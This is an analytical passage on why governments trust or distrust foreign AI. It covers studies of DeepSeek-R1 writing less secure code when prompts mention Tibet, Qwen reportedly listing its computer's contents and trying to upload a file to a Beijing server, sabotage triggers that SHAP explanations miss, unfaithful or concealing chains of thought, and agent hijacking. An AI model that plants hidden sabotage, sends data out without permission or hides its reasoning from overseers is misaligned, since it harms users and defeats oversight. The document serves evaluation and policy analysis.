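The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of the opening instruction. One version said only that the model was a helpful assistant that generates code. The others added a detail, such as that the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The researchers gave the model every task with every version five times, for a total of 30,250 tests, or 250 per version. The added details were irrelevant to the tasks, so they shouldn't have affected the quality of the code.

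With no added detail in the instruction, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When the instruction included the detail that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. The difference is 8.2 percentage points, a relative increase of about 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

The 27.2% corresponds to 68 flawed programs out of 250. If the 19% also came from 250 programs, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. That would be fairly convincing for a single comparison, but with 120 added details to compare, three or four such gaps could easily appear by chance. The pattern is stronger evidence, since CrowdStrike reports statistically significant increases for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China), all subjects that Beijing censors.

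Another AI model graded the programs and agreed with a human expert on 91% of a sample of 85. Although the 9% error rate is larger than the 8.2-point gap, errors that fell equally on all the programs would make the gap look smaller than it was. They could create a false gap only if the grader marked programs for Tibet more harshly than the others.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. It produced a working site, but anyone could open the page for managing users' accounts. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. When they asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much milder.

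The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. Sometimes its written reasoning contained a plan for the whole program, but its answer was still a refusal. CrowdStrike ran a downloaded copy of the model without DeepSeek's own filters, so the refusals must have come from the weights. CrowdStrike calls this behavior an "intrinsic kill switch", which differs from other uses of the term "kill switch".

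CrowdStrike sells security products and ends its report with an invitation to try them, so it gains if customers worry about AI-written code. However, the report lists the details CrowdStrike added to the instructions, and anyone with enough computing power can download DeepSeek-R1 and repeat the experiment. They would have to write their own 50 tasks, because the report doesn't include them.

### What the tests couldn't show

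DeepSeek might have deliberately trained the model to add more flaws to software for people the Chinese government dislikes. But this would be ineffective sabotage, because almost three-quarters of the programs for Tibet had no serious flaws, while almost a fifth of the programs with no political detail had them. The best argument that the increase is deliberate is that such a weak effect would be easy to deny.

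CrowdStrike thinks an accident is more likely. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained the model to respond negatively to certain subjects. The model could then have learned to associate those subjects with bad behaviour in general, which affected the code it wrote. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Both explanations predict more flaws when the instruction mentions Tibet, so another 30,000 tests would measure the rise more precisely without showing whether anybody intended it. DeepSeek's training records might show intent, since a sabotage programme would probably have left examples of insecure code linked to those subjects.

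A flaw is equally dangerous whether it is deliberate or accidental, so a company that wants secure code doesn't need to know which it is, but a government does, because sabotage in one product would be a reason to expect it in others.

CrowdStrike succeeded just by querying the model because it had guessed what to look for, and it admits that political subjects were fairly easy to anticipate. Microsoft's scanner would probably have missed the effect of the word "Tibet" even if it had tested that word. The scanner counts a phrase as a trigger for insecure code only if the phrase at least doubles the rate of flaws, and "Tibet" raised the rate by less than half.

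### A file for Beijing

The same question came up about a second Chinese model in October 2026. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead listed what was on the computer it was using and tried to send a test file to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing, according to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*. It had written in its reasoning that it wouldn't use any outside tools. Cohere competes with Alibaba and advertises its own models to governments as a "sovereign" alternative.

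The behaviour appeared in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, so a buyer who tested 10,000 actions would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing it. Cohere calculated that there might still be up to 100 attempts a week on a service handling 10 million actions a week. The attempt in the test failed because the test computer had no internet connection, so Cohere didn't need to understand the model to stop the file from leaving.

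The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that outside researchers thought the behaviour was probably left over from training. Alibaba had presumably trained the model in thousands of practice environments, and if these routinely stored files on the company's servers, the model might have learned to do the same. Critics also said that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour by typing the beginning of a network command and letting the model finish it. According to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without such help, and published its test records with a program for reproducing them.

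Qwen's weights were public and Cohere had a full record of the model's actions, but Cohere still couldn't tell whether anyone had planned them. According to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026), Cohere believes only the laboratory that trained the model can say. Alibaba could support the innocent explanation by opening its practice environments to inspectors, but a suspicious government would want to know whether the inspectors had seen all of them.

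## What an explanation can prove to a partner who doubts it

A supplier that can't prove its intentions can still offer to explain how its model reaches its outputs, as Vasile proposes. Explanations are useful when both governments want to find a model's mistakes. They are much weaker evidence when the supplier may be hiding something, because an explanation covers only the outputs somebody examined, and the supplier can often influence what the explanation shows.

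### How Shapley values work

SHAP, one of the tools Vasile would use on a targeting model, gives a post-hoc explanation of a single output by dividing the credit for it among the model's inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose a model scores how likely an object is to be a tank, using feature A (its heat) and feature B (its shape). With neither feature the score is 0. Feature A alone gives 0.2, feature B alone gives 0.4, and both together give 1.0. The two are worth more together than separately, so the method adds them in every possible order and averages what each contributes:

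| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B, then A | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.6 |

So heat gets 0.4 of the credit and shape gets 0.6. For a model with *n* features, the credit for feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every group of features *S* that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when only the features in *S* are known, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, every fraction is ½.

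A model usually can't run with an input missing, so the tool fills the gap with values from a reference set of other examples, which someone has to choose.

### Identical explanations for different models

Suppose a saboteur adds a third feature to the tank model, a radio signal that forces the score to 0. Neither the ally's test inputs nor the reference set contains the signal, so filling in that feature never changes the score and it gets a credit of 0. Heat still gets 0.4 and shape 0.6, as in the original model.

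If a test input contained the signal, the signal's credit would be −0.43 and the ally would see the sabotage at once. But a score of 0 for an obvious tank would reveal the sabotage even without an explanation.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that two neural networks can have the same SHAP scores for an input and still respond in completely different ways when one of the input's features changes. In the worst case, using the scores to predict that response is no better than guessing. Running the model many times with the feature changed can work better.

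A supplier could make an explanation more useful by adding a guarantee about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models down to a less complex set than the output alone does. They proved that SHAP explanations are informative for shallow decision trees but not for trees of unlimited depth. Other methods become informative if the supplier guarantees that the explanation holds for all inputs close to the one examined. But a distrustful ally would have to verify that guarantee, which may be as hard as verifying the model. The proofs also cover only data in tables, not images or text.

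### When the supplier has something to hide

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the value of an explanation depends on whether the people giving and receiving it want the same thing. A company developing a skin-cancer detector wants the doctors who use it to find the detector's faults, but a bank that has refused somebody a loan doesn't want to give that person evidence of discrimination.

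The bank has many ways to avoid doing so, because a complicated model has no single true reason for an output. Bordt and colleagues found that four explanation methods disagreed about which features mattered most to the same prediction by the same model. In a toy example, changing the reference set moved almost all the credit from one feature to another. The bank can also choose between models. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions but could have quite different explanations even where they agreed.

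The paper's most worrying example uses breast cancer data. A classifier trained on the correct labels reached 96% accuracy, and the same classifier was then trained again on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart.

They conclude that explanations are of little use to an examiner in this position. She can't check that an explanation has anything to do with the model unless she can run the model, and if she can run it, she would do better to ignore the explanation and test the model directly.

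Bordt and colleagues had European law and decisions about individuals in mind, but their argument also applies to states. Explanations should work much as Vasile hopes in his skin-cancer project, where the partners are cooperating, but a targeting model from an ally whose trustworthiness is in doubt is not a cooperative case. He would have the receiving state run the explanation tool itself. This is an improvement because the supplier no longer picks the method or the reference set, but the supplier still designs the model. The advice to ignore explanations goes slightly too far, since a state that sees that a model relies on a mark in the corner of the picture knows what to test next.

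Researchers have repeatedly shown that suppliers can manipulate post-hoc explanations to make a bad model look good, according to the review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

### Attempts to keep explanations honest

A supplier that can choose among true explanations may be able to mislead a partner without manipulating anything. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a bank that tells a rejected woman she would have got the loan with a higher income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. They found that an auditor often couldn't detect this selection even with full access to the procedure, because ordinary differences in settings changed the explanations more than the cherry-picking did. They recommend that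 the parties agree on the procedure in advance.

Cryptography can enforce such an agreement. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the supplier commits to a fixed set of secret weights, as in the schemes for monitoring data centres. With each output, the supplier sends an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the weights, that the supplier computed the explanation correctly from them. Both sides contribute to the random numbers, so the supplier can't pick convenient ones. On small models and three standard datasets, a proof took at most a minute and a half to produce and 0.12 seconds to check.

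This stops a supplier from explaining one model while using another, but it doesn't make the explanation more informative. The sabotaged tank model would pass, because its misleading explanation is correctly computed.

Inspectors can also choose their checks better. If they test only the factors that an explanation lists as important, a supplier has a reason to leave out an embarrassing one. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) concludes that this incentive disappears if inspectors reserve a small share of their checks for factors they choose regardless of the explanation. This would be a sensible rule for Vasile's "IAEA for algorithms", and it doesn't require more checks in total.

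Even an accurate, certified explanation may not produce trust. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a health insurer that uses a certified model to predict illness and raise premiums. Its customers may reasonably distrust the model anyway, because the insurer profits from overestimating their risks. An accurate explanation can also give people new reasons for distrust. If a partner's model favours the partner's own economy, a good explanation will rightly make cooperation less likely.

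### The written reasoning of language models

Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An ally could read this text without SHAP scores or special training, but it doesn't always show how the model reached its answer.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion that the user preferred a particular answer, to test whether the models' written reasoning would mention them. Across 12 models with public weights, the share of hint-changed answers whose reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier researchers had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The model's family and training method mattered more than its size, so developers can probably improve the rate.

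An ally who sees only the final answer learns much less than one who can also read the reasoning. In a keyword search, Young found the hint acknowledged in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers.

A model's final answer can sometimes be read from its internal activity long before it appears in the text. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found this in DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS on easy questions that mainly required recall. On difficult science questions, the written reasoning reflected more closely how the models reached their answers. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) similarly found that on simple tasks, fewer than 18% of the written steps were necessary for the answer in most of the general-purpose models tested. In OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks.

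Readers also struggle to tell which steps in a model's reasoning affect its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had small Qwen models solve mathematics problems, then restarted each solution 50 times from every step to see how the chance of reaching the same answer changed. In one solution, two sentences about checking for an error looked equally important, but one made no difference and the other raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Other AI models that read the solutions could only partly identify the important steps.

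Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure the faithfulness of explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an "open validation problem" because different tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. The experiments used models from early 2026 or before, so they don't show how the newest ones behave.

Written reasoning is still worth reading because it can reveal a model's plan to do harm. But these experiments mostly measured gaps that nobody had created on purpose. A hostile supplier could train a model to write innocent-looking reasoning, and Young cites work showing that models can hide information in text that looks ordinary to a human reader.

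### Rudin's alternative

Interpretable models, which Cynthia Rudin recommends, would avoid the problem. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box on every input, people could use it instead of the black box. If it matches on 90% of inputs, it is wrong on the other 10%, and users may not know which. An interpretable model provides its own explanation, which always matches what the model computes.

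Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

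Rudin had a similar experience predicting failures in New York's electrical grid. Accuracy varied by at most 1% between algorithms. Being able to read the models improved the predictions much more, because it helped her team find errors in the data. She therefore calls the tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data of this kind. Vasile accepts the tradeoff, but the choice he imagines between a transparent model and a more accurate black box may not arise for data such as financial records.

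Rudin's evidence is strongest for data in tables whose columns mean something by themselves, such as age or number of arrests. The brightness of a single pixel means almost nothing by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels would be bad at recognizing digits. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but she thinks developers can build some interpretability into those models too. Sonar recordings are probably more like pictures than tables in this respect.

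Language models are even further from Rudin's examples. A word's contribution depends on the words around it, and the model repeatedly chooses among tens of thousands of tokens instead of predicting "arrest" or "no arrest". Rudin notes that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Seven rules aren't enough to translate a page of Chinese, and a list long enough to do it would be about as hard to follow as the model's weights.

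Governments could still adopt Rudin's proposed rule forbidding black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The rule would suit emissions reporting and perhaps checks for money laundering, but it would be harder to accept in military projects because an interpretable model reveals how it makes decisions. Rudin answers a similar objection by arguing that people can't easily game a well-designed system without doing what it is meant to encourage, such as becoming more creditworthy to raise a credit score. That argument doesn't help with military systems, because an enemy who learned the rules for recognizing tanks would disguise its tanks.

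### How a shared model can carry data away

Vasile also wants explanations to reassure states that a shared model won't reveal their data. The danger comes partly from memorization. Training rewards a model for predicting its examples well, and the easiest way to predict a unique example, such as a patient's name next to a rare diagnosis, may be to store it. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues planted an invented secret number in a model's training text and found that the trained model assigned it a much higher probability than other numbers of the same form.

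In federated learning, each country keeps its original records but sends out model weights that still depend on them. In each round, the coordinator averages these weights, usually giving more influence to countries with more records. Suppose a weight starts at 0.30, and three countries with 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 records return 0.34, 0.28 and 0.40. The new weight is 0.5 × 0.34 + 0.3 × 0.28 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.334.

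These updates can reveal a record exactly. Suppose a country trains the digit network for one step on a single picture. For an active unit in the middle layer, the step changes the weight on dot *i* by −η*gxᵢ*, where *xᵢ* is the dot's brightness and *g* measures how strongly the unit's total affects the error. It also changes the unit's added number by −η*g*. The coordinator can divide the first change by the second to get *xᵢ*, and can recover the whole picture by doing this for all 784 dots.

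Training on many records at once mixes them together, but this doesn't reliably protect them. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch et al., 2021) showed that a coordinator who chooses the weights it sends out can still extract individual records. This is what Germany would fear from an American model.

Vasile's test, in which scientists alter one patient's record and check that the update barely changes, can't rule this out. In the example, a picture that hardly affected the weights would produce two tiny numbers, but their ratio would still equal the brightness of the dot. The test also covers only the patients whose records the scientists alter. A guarantee has to cover every record, including the most unusual, and every way of analysing the update, so the result isn't the "verifiable, technical guarantee of privacy" that Vasile describes. An explanation of the model's outputs doesn't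 provide that guarantee either, because it shows how inputs affect an answer, not what someone could work out about the training data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does provide a guarantee of this kind. It limits how much the presence of any one record can change the probability of any result. A training method *M* satisfies it if, for every two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record, and every set of possible results *R*,

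Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *R*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *R*]

Here exp(ε) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power ε. A smaller ε means more privacy. Including a record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely at ε = 0.1, and at most about 3,000 times as likely at ε = 8.

Imagine a spy who thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular patient's record was in the training data. The table shows how confident the finished model could make him at most:

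| ε | Largest factor | Spy's confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 8 | About 3,000 | 97% |

These are upper limits, and a model trained at ε = 8 may reveal much less in practice. But a government that wants a guarantee should ask for the value of ε, because models in both the first and last rows can be called "differentially private."

To train a model this way, a program works out how each record would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, adds the changes together and then adds random noise. The noise stops the division in the digit example from working. Practical methods usually also add a very small probability, called δ, to the limit in the formula. The guarantee comes from the procedure, so it holds even if nobody can understand the resulting weights.

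Differential privacy makes models less accurate. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Abadi and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 98.3% without privacy protection, 97% at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5, so the strongest protection made errors about six times as common. Later methods have reduced this loss but not eliminated it. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy at ε = 2, and said it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

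Performance tends to drop most on unusual cases, because the method deliberately limits what a model can learn from any one record. This is a serious drawback for a project meant to spot the first patients in a pandemic.

Differential privacy also protects individual records rather than secrets in general. If a drug company's formula appears in 100 records, a guarantee of ε = 0.1 for each record weakens to ε = 10 for the formula, which means that including the formula could change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to about 22,000. Britain could train its submarine detector so that nobody could tell whether a given recording was in the data, but the finished software would still reveal which submarines Britain can recognize.

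### Who checks that the noise was added

In a federated project, the coordinator can add the noise after it receives the updates. This protects patients from people who later obtain the finished model, but not from the coordinator, which has already seen the exact updates. A country that distrusts the coordinator should therefore limit the size of its own updates and add noise to them before sending them. Its engineers would have to check the program that does this, but they could read it like any other code, without needing to understand the model.

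The drawback is that the noise adds up, which makes the model less accurate. If ten countries each add as much noise as the coordinator would have added once, the total noise is √10 (about 3.2) times as large.

Partners who want the more accurate version have to check that the coordinator added the noise. They can't do this by looking at the finished weights, since noisy weights and ordinary ones are both just lists of numbers. An inspector could re-run parts of the training, as in proof of training, but would need the random numbers used to generate the noise, and anyone who has those can subtract it. So the check would have to run inside a neutral data centre that keeps the random numbers secret, or use a zero-knowledge proof like the one Yadav and colleagues use for explanations. Either method would show that the coordinator added the noise, but not that it deleted the exact updates.

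## Why states accept some foreign AI systems and refuse others

States sometimes refuse technology from rivals that they can inspect and accept opaque AI from allies, which suggests that opacity is not the main reason they distrust each other's AI. Britain let experts read a Chinese company's source code for nearly ten years, then excluded the company from its 5G mobile networks. The United States has banned its civilian agencies from using Chinese AI models whose weights anyone can download. But NATO has bought proprietary American AI software for its headquarters, although some of its members now want alternatives.

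### Ten years inside Huawei's code

The British case mostly concerns telephone equipment, not AI, but it is still a useful test because Huawei's programmers wrote the code line by line and other programmers can read it. If being able to read a rival's system were enough to produce trust, Britain should have come to trust Huawei's equipment.

In November 2010, under an arrangement with the British government, Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to look for security problems in the equipment it sold to British networks. Huawei owned the centre, but its 39 staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. From 2014 a board supervised the work. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on the subject, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The staff evaluated 42 products in 2019, according to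 the board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020).

The staff also had to show that the code they read was the code running in British networks. A program called a compiler translates source code into the machine instructions that equipment runs, so a supplier could show inspectors clean source code and ship instructions compiled from something else. To rule this out, inspectors compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the shipped version, a check called binary equivalence. By the time of the 2020 report, the centre had done this for eight product builds. Each needed a special project, because Huawei's normal production process didn't reliably produce software that inspectors could match. (Proof of training would do a similar job for an AI model.)

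The centre found that four British operators were using five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station, which multiplied the work. Many products contained old components that Huawei managed badly. The staff also found critical flaws in some fixed-line equipment, and Huawei's repairs introduced another major one. The HCSEC Oversight Board said it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks.

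The board told the government in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* that the risks had been sufficiently mitigated. Two years later, in the document catalogued as the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, it could offer only limited assurance because inspections had exposed new problems.

Greater transparency lowered confidence in Huawei. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. Inspectors could not improve the company's engineering by reading its code.

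Vasile could fairly reply that inspection helped Britain tolerate equipment it didn't trust. The NCSC thought the centre was part of the best way to manage the risk. It understood the defects fairly well, and in one case it had required Huawei to rewrite the code. However, Britain had accepted the equipment before the centre opened in 2010. The government had been managing Huawei's presence in fixed-line networks since 2005.

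### Why Britain changed its mind

In January 2020 the UK government decided to keep "high risk" suppliers, including Huawei, out of the most sensitive parts of the 5G network and to limit them to 35% of the part that connects phones to masts. In July it banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

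The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* attributes the decision to a change in American sanctions in May 2020. The new rules cut Huawei off from chips made with US technology, which meant it would have to redesign its supply chain. The NCSC concluded that it could no longer guarantee the security of the resulting products. Technology Decisions' *UK fully bans Huawei from 5G* reports that the agency expected the changes to make Huawei's products harder to analyse. The evaluation centre had already found that replacement components would take more work to check, and that it might have to examine fewer products as a result.

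Britain refused equipment that it expected to have trouble verifying, which on its face supports Vasile. But in this case the trouble came from rivalry between the United States and China. The United States restricted a Chinese company's supplies, which made the company's products harder to inspect, and Britain, an American ally, then banned them.

The official reason also doesn't fully explain the decision. The ban covers 5G equipment that Huawei had supplied before the new sanctions. The sanctions might make this equipment harder to repair and update, but they didn't change the code the centre had already read. The government was more lenient with Huawei's full-fibre broadband equipment, which the same sanctions affected. It gave operators up to two years to stop buying this equipment because a faster ban could have left them dependent on a single supplier.

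Others saw a political decision. Meyer (2020) wrote in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment* that the government had given in to the United States and to many of its own MPs. Segal, a technology policy expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, placed the ban in the context of American pressure, the coronavirus pandemic and China's crackdown in Hong Kong. These accounts are compatible with the official one, because the sanctions created a real technical problem for the NCSC and also let ministers change course without saying that they had yielded to Washington.

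The Oversight Board had no say in the ban. Its 2020 report came out two months afterwards and covered the previous year.

### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

A foreign government can see much more of DeepSeek's models than it usually can of an AI system. People can use the company's app, which sends their questions to computers in China, or download the weights of its main models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that anyone with the weights can run such a model without the developer's app and keep control of their data.

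Many governments have restricted DeepSeek anyway. According to Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies*, Belgium, Italy and Taiwan have forbidden officials to use it, while Canada, the Czech Republic, India and the Netherlands have limited its use. ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* adds bans on government systems in Australia and South Korea. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*, Virginia issued its ban in February 2025, citing security flaws that researchers had found, including unencrypted transmission, and the possibility that the Chinese government might obtain users' data.

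The broadest American restriction is a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order, dated 24 July 2026 and made public in October, that requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) gives the reasons. DeepSeek keeps its servers in China, where the law gives the government extensive access to companies' computers. Its sign-up process collects personal information, and officials might type in sensitive material. DHS also says the models may contain malware or other weaknesses.

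Most of these concerns apply to the app and not to a downloaded model:

| Concern | DeepSeek's own app | Weights on the user's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and personal data reach China | Yes | No, unless other software sends them |
| Security flaws in the iPhone app | Yes | No |
| Censored or slanted answers | Yes | Yes |
| Obeying an attacker's instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden function in the model | Possible | Possible, but inspectors can search for it |

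Vasile's argument is about the last row, which the order touches on when it mentions malware in the models. But DHS cites research that found critical flaws in the iPhone app, which is not evidence about the weights.

The order covers the downloaded models too, because it extends to other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. American companies such as Snowflake and Vercel use DeepSeek's models in their services, according to Mint's *US bans DeepSeek AI from government systems*. An agency may therefore have to remove an American product even if the model inside it runs on American computers and never contacts China. The order makes no exception for models with public weights, but agencies can request one if they have a compelling justification, such as a critical task they couldn't otherwise perform.

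CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out that some of the privacy concerns would also apply to American models. DeepSeek differs from them in which government can demand the data. China's foreign ministry replied that Washington was stretching the idea of national security and politicizing trade, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*.

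The order can be read more charitably. A ban on everything connected with DeepSeek is easy to enforce, whereas a rule that allowed the weights would require each agency to check how every supplier had installed them. Scanning for hidden functions is still unreliable. Even if the chance of sabotage is tiny, a cautious official with plenty of other models to choose from loses little by refusing DeepSeek's.

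### What the American evaluators measured

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones. It published the results in September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

One test measured how often AI agents followed malicious instructions that they came across during a task, for example in an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents built on the leading American models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when the evaluators used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading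 Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

These problems are good reasons for a government to be careful with the models. CAISI could measure all of them by giving the models inputs and examining the outputs. None of the published key findings is about a hidden function. As with Huawei, most of the security problems look like poor protection against attackers in general, and an attacker from any country could exploit them. The slanted answers, however, reflect the political demands of a particular government.

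The evaluators had reason to please Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, who introduced their results as a comparison of American and "adversary AI" that showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". He objected to the models' foreign origin, so a European minister could make the same argument against buying American models.

CAISI's next DeepSeek evaluation better showed what outside testing can do. In April 2026, CAISI downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran it on rented chips. DeepSeek's published results suggested that V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put it about eight months behind the frontier.

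The gap appeared on tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported. On a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a private programming test that CAISI had written, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI had committed to its list of tests beforehand, so it couldn't pick the ones on which V4 did badly. It had checked a foreign company's claims about an opaque model and found them too generous, without having to interpret the model's weights. It also reported that V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests, a result unfavorable to American companies.

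### What makes AI hard for allies to share

Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* explains why even allies may find it hard to accept each other's AI systems. It describes six obstacles, and opacity is only part of one. Three affect operations: some allies have far more AI than others, allies are reluctant to share data, and enemies can corrupt the data they do share. The other three affect decisions. AI leaves less time for consultation, commanders may be unsure whether to trust it, and enemies can use it to spread disinformation between allies.

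Sharing data may be the hardest of these problems to solve, and it carries two risks that transparent models would not remove. Allies usually share finished intelligence, such as the location of a missile site, without revealing how they know. An AI system needs large quantities of raw images or signals, which reveal how good a country's sensors are. A partner may also use the data for its own purposes. Lin-Greenberg notes that Turkey may have used intelligence meant for operations against Islamic State to target Kurdish forces.

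Sharing also makes an alliance's security depend on its least careful member. An enemy can corrupt a jointly trained target detector by planting false images in the files of whichever country protects them worst, and the resulting errors will affect every member.

Lin-Greenberg suggests that cryptography could help with the reluctance to share. In secure multiparty computation, several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Suppose three allies want to know their total number of submarine detections without revealing their individual counts. The first has 12 detections, so it picks three random numbers that add up to 12, such as 5, −9 and 16. It keeps one and sends one to each partner. The others do the same with their counts of 7 and 20. Each ally then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to 39, the true total,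 but no ally has seen another's count. Real systems use the same idea for much longer calculations, including running an image classifier, but they are considerably slower than ordinary computation.

NATO has faced a similar shortage of time before. Before 1978, it expected about 30 days' warning of a Soviet attack, which gave its leaders a week to decide how to respond. Soviet modernization cut the warning to 14 days and left leaders four days to decide. NATO responded by letting its commanders take some defensive measures without waiting for politicians. Lin-Greenberg thinks allies could do the same for AI, although a junior commander with that authority would be a better target for a faked order.

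On opacity, he left open whether officers trust information from AI less than the same information from another source. He proposed experiments with alliance decision-makers to find out.

### NATO buys Maven

In 2019, the head of Air Combat Command did not yet trust the drone-video AI from Project Maven, an American military programme. In 2025, NATO bought a system that grew out of the programme.

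The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from many sources to help commanders find threats and choose a response. NATO's technology agency, NCIA, completed the purchase on 25 March 2025 (*NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) noted that the purchase came during arguments with Washington over tariffs, Ukraine and the future of the alliance. By March 2026 NATO was installing the system in all its operational headquarters, a senior officer told Janes (2026).

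NATO's top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, has said he has yet to find anything that combines such varied data as flexibly as Palantir's system, according to CNA's *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*. The system's capabilities seem to have outweighed any worry about how it works.

This counts against the claim that states can't cooperate through systems they can't verify. But NATO may have examined the software more closely than it has said in public, and officers can check some of such a system's output, for example by looking at the satellite image behind a suggested target. They can't check for missed targets this way, which is the problem the American officer had with the British submarine software. Where even allies are nervous, states can still take smaller steps. A 2019 agreement between the United States and Singapore,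 for example, concentrated on using AI for disaster relief and humanitarian aid.

### Fear of being cut off

Some governments that share Maven through NATO don't want to depend on Palantir at home. CNA reports that France is developing its own platform, Arcadia, and hopes to have it in the field by mid-2027. The Netherlands wants to replace its Palantir software within two years. Germany has left Palantir off its shortlist for a similar system. A person familiar with the German plans said the systems on the list wouldn't match Palantir's, but could do about 80% of what the army needs within a year.

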